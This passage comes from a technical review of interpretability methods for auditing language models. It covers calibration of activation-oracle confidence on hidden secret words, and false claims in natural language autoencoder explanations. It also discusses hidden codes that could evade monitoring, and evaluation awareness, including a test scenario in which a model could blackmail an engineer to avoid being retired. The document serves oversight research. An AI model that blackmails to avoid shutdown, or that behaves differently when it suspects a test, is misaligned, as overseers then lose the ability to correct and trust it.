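Correcting the confidences to 60% and 40% removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.60, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. The Brier score is only slightly better than the constant guess's, because the ordering is weak. A constant guess equal to the overall accuracy a always has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is a useful benchmark for real oracles.

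### Five ways to get a confidence

All five methods start from the same saved activations, and the oracle answers with those activations injected.

1. **Answer probability.** The oracle writes its most likely answer. The program finds the answer word in the output and multiplies together the probabilities that the oracle gave to its tokens.
2. **Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most common word becomes the answer, and its share of the 20 becomes the confidence. If 15 of them are "blue", the answer is "blue" at 75%.
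3. **Written number.** After the oracle has answered, the program asks, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" The oracle writes a number, which the program divides by 100.
4. **Scored labels.** The program asks about confidence again, but offers five replies, from "very low" to "very high". It doesn't let the oracle choose one. It calculates how probable the oracle makes each label, rescales the five values to add up to 1, and uses the share of "very high" as the confidence.
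5. **Forced choice.** The program tries each of the 20 possible secret words as the answer, calculates its probability, and rescales the 20 values to add up to 1. The word with the largest share is the answer, and that share is the confidence.

The results across the four oracles were:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, all four | AUROC, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
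| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.255 | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement, default setting | 22–43% | 0.057 | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.582 | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Scored labels | 22–43% | 0.425 | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078 | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

Forced choice had the best AUROC on every oracle. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least nine in ten were right for each of the four oracles. On Qwen3-8B, agreement had a slightly lower calibration error than forced choice but a worse Brier score (0.163 against 0.100), so forced choice was more useful overall.

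Judged by Brier score, answer probability did little or no better than a constant guess on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. On Qwen3-8B, attaching the overall accuracy of 41% to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.243. Answer probability scored slightly worse, 0.246, because its values were mostly too low, even though its AUROC of 0.840 shows that it usually ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On Gemma 2 9B, answer probability had the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.037, but its AUROC was only 0.666, and its Brier score of 0.162 was only slightly better than the 0.170 a constant guess would have scored.

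### Why the written number fails

The written confidence number was close to useless on every oracle. Gemma 2 9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's wrote higher numbers on average for wrong answers than for right ones. For one pair of answers about a target hiding "blue", the oracle wrote 100 both times, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

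Asking the oracle the same question, but measuring the probability it assigns to each confidence label, gives a usable signal. The probability of "very high" tended to be larger when the answer was right. But "very high" was the most likely label for nearly every answer, so letting the oracle pick a label would have been as uninformative as having it write a number. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracle has kept a chat model's tendency to express high confidence, whatever the activations contain.

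Research on ordinary models supports this explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that simple probes could read a well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model's activations, even though the probability the model wrote was overconfident. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's reported confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. When an oracle writes "100", it may therefore mean little more than that the oracle will stick to its answer.

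Torrielli and colleagues also tried a confidence measure that only works for oracles. They injected the activations at five strengths, from half to one and a half times the default, and counted how often the answer stayed the same, reasoning that a clear reading should not change with small changes in strength. This measure separated right from wrong answers moderately well on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.763, but not at all on Gemma 2 9B. With five answers, the confidence can take only five values, and its calibration error was at least 0.40 on every oracle.

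### Competition between phrasings

Forced choice more than doubled the accuracy of two of the oracles without giving them any new information from the target. Accuracy rose because forced choice removed other outputs that had taken probability away from the secret word.

Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 50%, "gold" 24%, the other 19 candidates 6% together, and everything else 20%. In free text, its most likely answer is "secret", a word from the auditor's question. Forced choice counts only the 20 candidates, so "gold" gets 24/(24 + 6) = 80%. Researchers call this surface form competition, because all possible strings share a fixed total probability.

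For each oracle, at least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words. They were words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", or they were empty. When forced to choose among the candidates on those same questions, the oracles picked the secret word 32% to 48% of the time. They picked it in 23% to 30% of the cases where none of the 20 sampled answers had named it. A fixed guess would be right 5% of the time, so the oracles had more information than their text revealed. Jakkli and colleagues suspected this from their 15 multiple-choice questions, and 6,000 answers per oracle are much stronger evidence.

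The wrong answers also affect how to interpret the AUROC of the free-text methods. Telling "gold" from "password" is easier than telling "gold" from an equally plausible "silver", and an auditor could reject "password" without a confidence score. In an audit for a hidden goal, the wrong answers may be much more believable. The forced-choice results are better evidence that confidence can separate correct answers from believable wrong ones, because the wrong answers there are always other candidates and the AUROC is still above 0.92.

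The free-text methods also had some help from the list. To extract an answer, the program searched the output for any of the 20 words and took the output's first word only if it found none. An auditor with no list would need another way to extract the answer.

### Tuning agreement with a few known secrets

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat its most common answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. How closely the two match depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a low temperature, the oracle gives the same answer nearly every time, so agreement is close to 100% whether or not the answer is right. At a higher temperature, the answers vary more and agreement falls.

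On Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.334 at a temperature of 0.3, fell to 0.057 at 1.0, and rose to 0.083 at 1.5. Accuracy changed much less, from 42% to 37%. The best temperature was different for each oracle: 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.75 for Gemma 2 9B, and 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B.

An auditor who knows the secret words of some targets can tune the temperature so that the oracle's average agreement on those words equals its accuracy on them. If the oracle is right 40% of the time on them, the auditor raises the temperature until the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples on average. Torrielli and colleagues found that five known words were enough to come near the best setting.

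How much this tuning helps depends on the oracle. On Gemma 3 27B, tuning on five known words reduced the error on the remaining words only from 0.135 to 0.124. On Qwen3-8B, the default was already the best setting, and tuning on five words gave an average error of 0.075. The case for tuning is strongest for Gemma 2 9B, where agreement at the default setting had a Brier score of 0.183, worse than the 0.171 of a well-chosen constant guess. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave a Brier score of 0.145. Torrielli and colleagues call the default a safe choice for auditors without labels, since its worst calibration error is lower than that of any other free-text method. However, Gemma 2 9B is one of only four oracles tested, and there the default had a worse Brier score than the constant guess.

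Calibration also depends on the number of samples. With three samples, the most common answer always has a share of at least a third, so weak answers look stronger than they are. On Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.240 with three samples, 0.131 with five, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty. Ten samples therefore give most of the improvement that twenty do.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

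Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter on the same game. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% without the filter to 94.3% with it, but only 19.4% of the items passed.

Out of 1,000 questions, the oracle would answer about 466 correctly without the filter. The filter would keep 194 answers, of which 183 would be right and 11 wrong. This would suit an auditor who wants a few leads to follow up, at least if wrong leads take a lot of work to check. But the filter can't establish that nothing in a model is hidden, because it discards about 60% of the correct answers, and the auditor can't distinguish a discarded answer from one the oracle never had.

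### Recalibration with labels

With enough labelled examples, an auditor can correct a badly scaled confidence after the fact. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces each confidence c with

new c = σ(a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a and b are two constants fitted to the labelled data. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so recalibration can repair the scale of a confidence but not its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

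Torrielli and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first split the 6,000 answers at random, fitted the constants on one half and measured the error on the other, so the same 20 secrets appeared in both halves. Then they fitted the constants on ten secret words and measured the error on the other ten. The calibration errors for Qwen3-8B, before and after Platt scaling, were:

| Method | Same words: before → after | New words: before → after |
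|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Agreement, default setting | 0.067 → 0.024 | 0.061 → 0.094 |
| Written number | 0.579 → 0.009 | 0.691 → 0.219 |
| Scored labels | 0.423 → 0.026 | 0.525 → 0.152 |
| Forced choice | 0.081 → 0.016 | 0.076 → 0.040 |

When the words were the same, recalibration worked for every method. The written number ended with the lowest error in the table, even though it contains almost no information. Recalibration had turned its near-constant "100" into a near-constant 41%, which is the constant guess from the earlier example. For this reason, Torrielli and colleagues recommend choosing between methods by AUROC once labels are available. By that measure, answer probability is about as good as agreement and needs one answer instead of twenty.

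Recalibration worked less well on new words. On Qwen3-8B, it made agreement less well calibrated and left the written number with an error of 0.219. The written number barely varied, so recalibration could do little more than replace it with the accuracy on the ten fitted words. The remaining error therefore mostly reflects how much harder the other ten were. The problem was smaller on Qwen3.6-27B, where the written number's error on new words fell to 0.035. Each result depends on a single random split of the words, so a low error could mean only that the two sets happened to be equally hard.

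### Calibration on average and on one model

Accuracy varied widely between words. Using agreement, the oracle on Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time when the target hid "moon" and 12% when it hid "rock". On Gemma 3 27B, "rock" was one of the easiest words, at 59%, and "song" was the hardest, at 5%. On Gemma 2 9B, the oracle never found "song" or "wave" in 300 attempts at each.

An auditor normally examines one model with one secret, but the published calibration errors pool all 20 targets, so they apply to an auditor who examines many models with secrets of mixed difficulty. If an oracle attaches 50% confidence to all its answers about two targets, and is always right about one and always wrong about the other, its calibration error over both is zero, but its confidence is wrong for each. For the Gemma 2 9B target hiding "song", any confidence above zero was too high, and asking the same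 oracle another 300 questions would probably not have helped.

Torrielli and colleagues' advice on which method to prefer is less likely to depend on the choice of words than any particular calibration error is. When they redrew the 20 words at random 1,000 times, forced choice beat the other methods on AUROC in nearly every draw.

Applying a tuned temperature to a different kind of secret is a larger step. Tuning and recalibration need targets whose secrets the auditor already knows, which in practice means secrets that someone has planted. Nobody has shown that a temperature tuned on planted nouns gives the right confidence for a goal that a model acquired by accident. All four oracles also share one training recipe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a similar problem in ordinary models, where earlier researchers found that fixed confidence probes generalised poorly.

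Even the results without labels depend partly on labels, because for three of the four oracles, the researchers chose which layer to read by checking where the oracle named the known secret words most accurately. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time when it read activations from three quarters of the way through the target, but only 6% of the time when it read them from halfway. An auditor with no known secrets to test the oracle on could easily have picked the wrong layer.

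### When the auditor has no list

Forced choice works only if the correct answer is among the candidates, because the probabilities add up to 100% even when it is missing. If a target hides "gold" and the list contains only the other 19 words, one of them must still rank first, and it may do so with high confidence. A simple test would be to remove the correct word from each list and see how far the confidence falls. Without that test, a high score shows only that one candidate fits better than the others.

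Listing hidden goals is also harder than listing nouns. The same goal can be phrased in dozens of ways, and because the method multiplies token probabilities, a longer phrasing tends to score lower regardless of its meaning.

Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that the case with neither candidates nor labels is the hardest and the most important for auditing. They argue that an auditor in this case needs a good ranking of answers more than exact probabilities, since the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand. Agreement and answer probability provide such a ranking, with an AUROC of at least 0.666. But checking by hand requires independent evidence, and for some questions, such as what a model believes about its own situation, there may be no ground truth to check against.

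Agreement is also harder to measure when the answer is more than one word. Two descriptions of a hidden goal may share one claim and differ on another. *DECK* (2026), which classifies the errors of ordinary language models by consistency and confidence, proposes splitting each long answer into separate claims and counting how many samples contain each one. It lists two unsolved problems: matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder them, and assigning a probability to a claim whose wording varies across samples.

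### Consistent and wrong

Agreement measures how consistently the oracle gives the same answer across samples. Random errors scatter over many answers, so agreement is low, but samples that all share a bias agree on a wrong answer. *DECK* calls such errors in ordinary models "entrenched", such as a claim that repeats a common misconception.

Oracles can be confident in wrong answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the Qwen oracle answered 10 or 12 to arithmetic problems of every kind, and a filter based on repeated samples might have let those answers through. Some of the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned on secret-keeping targets were nearly certain of wrong words. Answer probability and forced choice are no safer than repeated sampling, because they use the same biased distribution directly.

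Shared knowledge can cause this kind of bias. An oracle that infers "doctor" from the dosage question will do so in all 20 samples, whether or not the target drew the same conclusion. In the secret-word game, Torrielli and colleagues found that wrong answers copied from the rebuilt text usually received lower confidence than correct ones. An auditor can't rely on that difference in confidence when the rebuilt text leads to a plausible answer.

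Sampling the same question 20 times without the activations would be a useful check. If the oracle still outputs "doctor" 19 times, the agreement among its samples reflects its prior about such questions. Comparing separately trained oracles would help expose biases from a single training run, but not those shared by all copies of the target.

### Training calibration into the interpreter

Measuring confidence from outside leaves the oracle as it is. Jakkli and colleagues, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, called for training oracles explicitly to admit uncertainty. There is a standard way to do so for ordinary models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method by Damani and colleagues at MIT in which a model gives an answer together with a confidence q, and receives the reward

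reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by being right more often and by stating its true chance of being right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* takes another route and trains reasoning models to write down the confidence that a calibrated probe reads from their activations.

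Later work on interpreters has mostly tried to reduce errors instead. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to rebuild the source text from a single activation, and had a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. They generated several reconstructions of each text and trained the interpreter to prefer those that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this training raised the share of credit on questions about the text from 46% to 61%, compared with 42% for an activation oracle. An auditor can read the rebuilt text and see what the answer is based on, but isn't given a probability that the text is right. The training also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from under 1% to 28%.

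Rewarding accuracy alone can also teach an interpreter to claim less. When *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. Hedged descriptions are less likely to be wrong, but an auditor cannot tell from the hedging how likely an error is.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to trained calibration. It trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, with the Brier score as part of the reward. The model has the whole conversation, so it isn't interpreting isolated activations. The probabilities it wrote after reasoning averaged an AUROC of 0.823 across five oversight tests, compared with 0.907 for the probabilities of its answer tokens without reasoning. The written probabilities were the weaker signal even after training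 with a calibration reward, although the two methods differ in both the use of reasoning and the form of the answer.

Training an activation oracle with such a reward would require many answers marked right or wrong. The million examples in the original training set could provide them, but there an answer is labeled right if it fits the text. An oracle trained on these labels could learn exactly how often it recovers the text and still be badly calibrated about what the target has concluded from it. Planted secrets provide better labels, and an oracle trained on many varied secrets might stay calibrated on new ones. In the tests so far, though, calibration sometimes failed to carry over from ten common nouns to ten others.

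## Natural language autoencoders and false claims in their explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training compares the rebuilt activation with the original, so an NLA doesn't need the text-derived labels that activation oracles learn from. Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The method does well by that standard, but most of the specific details in the descriptions are false.

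### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to write a description and one special token that marks where the activation goes. The program replaces that token's vector with the activation, multiplied by a large constant, and the verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages. The prompt doesn't include the target's input text or a question about it. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear transformation turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

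Training reduces the reconstruction error

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so the NLA, like an oracle, loses any information in the length. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

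The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error can't be backpropagated through its word choices. For the open models, training samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

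The verbalizer and reconstructor need supervised training before reinforcement learning. Without it, the verbalizer was a plain copy of the target model and wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

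### What a good reconstruction establishes

The FVE has a built-in no-activation control. If the verbalizer did not use the activation, its descriptions would carry no information about it, and the reconstructor could do no better than predicting the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. A score of 0.7 therefore shows that the descriptions contain information about the activation. A high score on many of the question-answering benchmarks described earlier does not show this.

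Slava Chalnev, who independently developed almost the same method, confirmed this in a different way. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a version for Qwen3-8B that learned its first descriptions from the LatentQA data and from predicting nearby tokens, without summaries by Claude. When the program rebuilt an activation from its description, the closest match among 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles.

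Text inversion is still possible, and the method encourages it. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own early and middle layers, so the easiest way to make it reproduce an activation is to give it the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their verbalizer can't quote everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs are often longer, but they do see it quote some sentences. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post from July 2026, cites an earlier experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text alone, without seeing the activation. Activations could be reconstructed about as well from its descriptions as from the verbalizer's. If that result is general, a high FVE doesn't show whether a description reports the target's state or only summarizes its input well.

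Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests with known answers, such as whether the descriptions reveal a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though on one classification test the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so they use the tests to compare stages of training, not to show that the NLA finds information that isn't in the text.

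A description can also get a high FVE largely by naming the final token correctly, whatever else it contains. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post from May 2026, examined 40,000 descriptions by the public NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all of those its author read have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the surrounding text, and an account of the final token. Removing the first two parts barely affected reconstruction, while removing the third harmed it much more.

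False sentences could survive training in two other ways. Suppose the activation comes from the question about reducing a blood-pressure drug for a patient with failing kidneys. Training could produce a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor in which, say, an unusual comma means "medicine". Or the verbalizer could write, falsely, that a pharmacist is asking about a heart drug, which could still help the reconstructor produce nearly the right activation.

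### Looking for a hidden code

A private code is a real possibility. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Reordering the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small losses, which didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions and cutting the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but both changes remove content, so a loss is expected with or without a code.

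Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper measured how far changing a description moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of the distance to the activation rebuilt from a different conversation's description. A typical paraphrase moved it 2.1% of the way, and shuffling all the words moved it 15.2%. Denamganaï takes the effect of shuffling as a sign that the two modules share a convention about word order, but shuffling also destroys ordinary grammar, so any reader of English would lose some of the meaning. About one paraphrase in twenty moved the activation more than a quarter of the way, and nothing in its wording showed why.

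These tests can detect a code in an explanation's wording but not in its content. If "Sarah gives away marbles" regularly stands for "Alice gives away apples", a French translation preserves the false statement, and the reconstructor can still use it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes the interpreter mentioned earlier, a Qwen2.5-7B NLA that was first trained on deliberately false summaries by Claude and went on making almost only false claims. After the supervised stage, its FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normal NLA, but by the end of training its FVE was 0.68 and the normal NLA's was 0.70. The researchers suggest two explanations, which may both be right. The reconstructor could have used the final token, which the false descriptions usually still quoted correctly. An NLA trained only on passages about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims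 may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use.

The same researchers found that training does remove content that carries no information. They added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every one of Claude's summaries, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence from the verbalizer's output within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A constant sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help it, so the same pressure doesn't remove the claim.

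### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers can check a description's claims about the input text against the text itself, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

1. They ran the NLA on ordinary documents, such as an article about Korean historical records.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims that the document could confirm or refute.
3. Haiku compared each claim with the document and decided whether the document supported it. It also recorded whether the claim concerned a theme, a named entity or a specific detail, and how closely it was related to the document.

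According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% about entities and 24% about details. The false claims were usually close to the truth. For instance, one description of the Korean article named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that fits the subject but does not appear in the article.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning, while the FVE rose and the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that this training doesn't directly encourage confabulation. In the Qwen2.5-7B replication, though, the share of the normal NLA's claims that were true of the text fell from 21% after the supervised stage to 7.6% at the end. The replication used a much smaller model, less data and a different judge, so both results can be correct. Neither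 suggests that more of the same training would make the descriptions more accurate.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports similar problems on Qwen3.6-27B. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Ten language models compared descriptions from before and after this training and chose the later ones 54.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance.

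An NLA can also leave out information in the activation. Chalnev gave the target model multiplication problems and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe recovered the first digit every time, but none of the 50 descriptions contained the right answer. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15. The same NLA was also no better than chance at revealing what language a text was in (51%, against 99.5% for a probe). This was apparently because Chalnev had trained it only on English, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%.

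A comparison with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned features, was more favourable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the features active in an activation and the NLA's description of it. They caution that features tend to be broader than the NLA's claims. A feature for Korean history would support a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle, so the agreement is mainly evidence that the NLA gets themes right.

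### Which claims are more likely to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes, and the figures of 64% and 24% support this advice. They found two other regularities that might help a reader tell true claims from false ones.

The first is repetition. They ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The ten activations are not independent evidence, however, because they come from the same passage and the same verbalizer describes them all. This regularity may also partly overlap with the one about themes, since a document's theme stays the same over ten tokens, while an invented quotation may change.

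The second comes from deleting one claim at a time and remeasuring the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns hold only on average, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the deletion test doesn't measure truth. If it did, they reason, a false claim would do equally badly whether or not it was related to the text. The observed order would be expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, with true claims first because they are usually closest. They add that a real penalty on false claims should have reduced their number during training, but the number did not fall.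 Closeness still helps a reader choose among themes, because a description close to the subject is usually right about the theme, but it helps little with details.

Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction can detect a change to one claim in a description of a conversation, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor turns the original and altered descriptions into activations, and the test checks which is closer to the real activation. The original was closer 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance. When the original was compared with descriptions of other conversations instead, it was closer in all 320 comparisons.

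The geometry explains why. The rebuilt activation already misses the real one by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly sideways to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is about

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

an increase of 0.06 degrees, which is also what Denamganaï measured for versions with one false claim. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim intact increases the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The reconstruction score therefore penalises a true description in new words more than a false one in the old words.

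The 60.2% depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the original description is true, but most of the claims by Qwen2.5-7B verbalizers in the replication were false. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where even a good judge of truth would do no better than chance. Repeating the test with originals verified against the conversation would show whether the reconstructor does better when one version is true.

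The forum post on rewards tested larger changes. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider for the public NLAs, with losses of 0.394 and 0.103. The author concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on specifics, even though nine in ten are false. That is probably too strong, because the swaps also affected the true specifics, possibly including the quoted final token, and a new name can mislead the reconstructor in addition to removing the old one. Deleting only the false specifics would measure what they contribute.

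### Claims about what the model is thinking

These error rates and regularities all concern claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that their results don't extend to claims about the model's cognition, which can't be checked against a document. An auditor usually wants claims about cognition, such as "the model is hiding its uncertainty about the dose", which could matter a great deal. A claim like "the text concerns kidney disease" is of little use to someone who already has the text.

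Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what it does. In "a question about drug doses in kidney failure, where the model is hiding its uncertainty", the first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. The second half could then be false without making the reconstruction worse. They propose printing the two parts in separate fields, with the second marked as a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour.

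The reconstruction score is at least somewhat sensitive to the second half. If the activation does encode uncertainty, mentioning it should improve the reconstruction, and Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can affect the result. But the improvement may be tiny, and any wording that moves the vector in the same direction would produce the same improvement. They also recommend treating the measured rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the rate for claims about thinking. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured the second rate, and it could be lower.

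### Where related models enter the loop

The work on Opus 4.6 used Claude models at every stage. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the initial summaries, the verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of Opus 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted and judged the claims. These models all come from one developer and may share assumptions about what a language model would be thinking.

Such an assumption could go undetected through the whole process. Suppose Opus 4.5 tends to guess that a model reading a medical question is thinking about patient safety. The verbalizer learns to write "concern for patient safety" when an activation comes from a medical text. The reconstructor learns to associate the phrase with medical texts, so the phrase improves the reconstruction. A Claude judge then rates the claim as reasonable. None of these steps establishes whether the target model represented patient safety.

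The initial summaries clearly have a lasting influence. The fixed format of the Gemma descriptions follows the instructions for writing the summaries, which specify that the final feature should explain the last token. The experiment with false summaries shows that their accuracy matters as well as their style. Chalnev's version doesn't use Claude's summaries but still produces plausible guesses about the surrounding text, so the summaries can't be the only source of confabulation.

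The checks differ in how much they depend on these related models:

| Check | What supplies the verdict | Independent of the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The real activation, compared with the reconstructor's output | No, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer |
| Reordering, paraphrasing, translating | The same reconstructor | No, though the changes can expose a code in the wording |
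| Sparse autoencoder features | A separately trained dictionary of features | Partly, because someone must still match features to claims |
| A model judge with the input text | A related model, but with the evidence in front of it | Partly |
| Searching the input for names and numbers | The text | Yes |
| Inspecting the target's training data | The data | Yes |

Circularity is a limited concern when Claude judges claims about the text, because the judge can check the text to see, for example, whether an article mentions a chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Haiku as generally reliable, with some misclassifications. The studies of Qwen NLAs found even more errors, so the high rate of false claims is not specific to Claude judging Claude. A judge that shares the verbalizer's assumptions would be a much greater problem for claims about thinking, because it would have no text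 to check them against.

Denamganaï's paraphrase test has a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both the target model and the model that rewrote the descriptions, and the verbalizer was built from the same model family. Denamganaï acknowledges that conventions from their shared pretraining could survive the rewriting.

### Bringing in evidence from outside

A search for names and numbers can serve as a training signal as well as a check. The forum post describes adding a term to the verbalizer's reward for the share of names and numbers in each description that appear in the original text. Over 800 further steps, that share rose from 12% to 42% on texts not used in training, while the FVE stayed almost the same, at 0.419 compared with 0.413. The ten model judges now preferred the retrained NLA 83.6% of the time. So at least some of the false details had been unnecessary for reconstruction,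 and true ones could serve equally well.

This is more encouraging than the earlier attempt to penalise false claims, which made descriptions vaguer. However, the new term rewards exact matches with the input, so it also trains the verbalizer to do text inversion, and a verbalizer can raise its share of matches by naming fewer things. The term makes descriptions more accurate about the text, which an auditor can already read, but adds no check on their claims about the model's thinking.

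The Anthropic study includes an example of outside evidence for such a claim. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply switched to Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages, which requires no model judge, in five transcripts that each switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the correct language long before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Because of this pattern, the researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

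The count and the training data come from outside the loop, and they support the theme the descriptions suggested. They don't confirm the more specific claim that the model believed the user was Russian, because an activation that only prepared a Russian reply could have produced the same descriptions. Not every suspicion will be traceable to a faulty batch of data. The same NLA also reported that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and a suspicion that a model never expresses may leave no such record.

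## Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Recent models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

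Nobody has an answer key for what Opus 4.6 suspected about Kyle, as researchers do for a planted secret word.

### From descriptions to a rate

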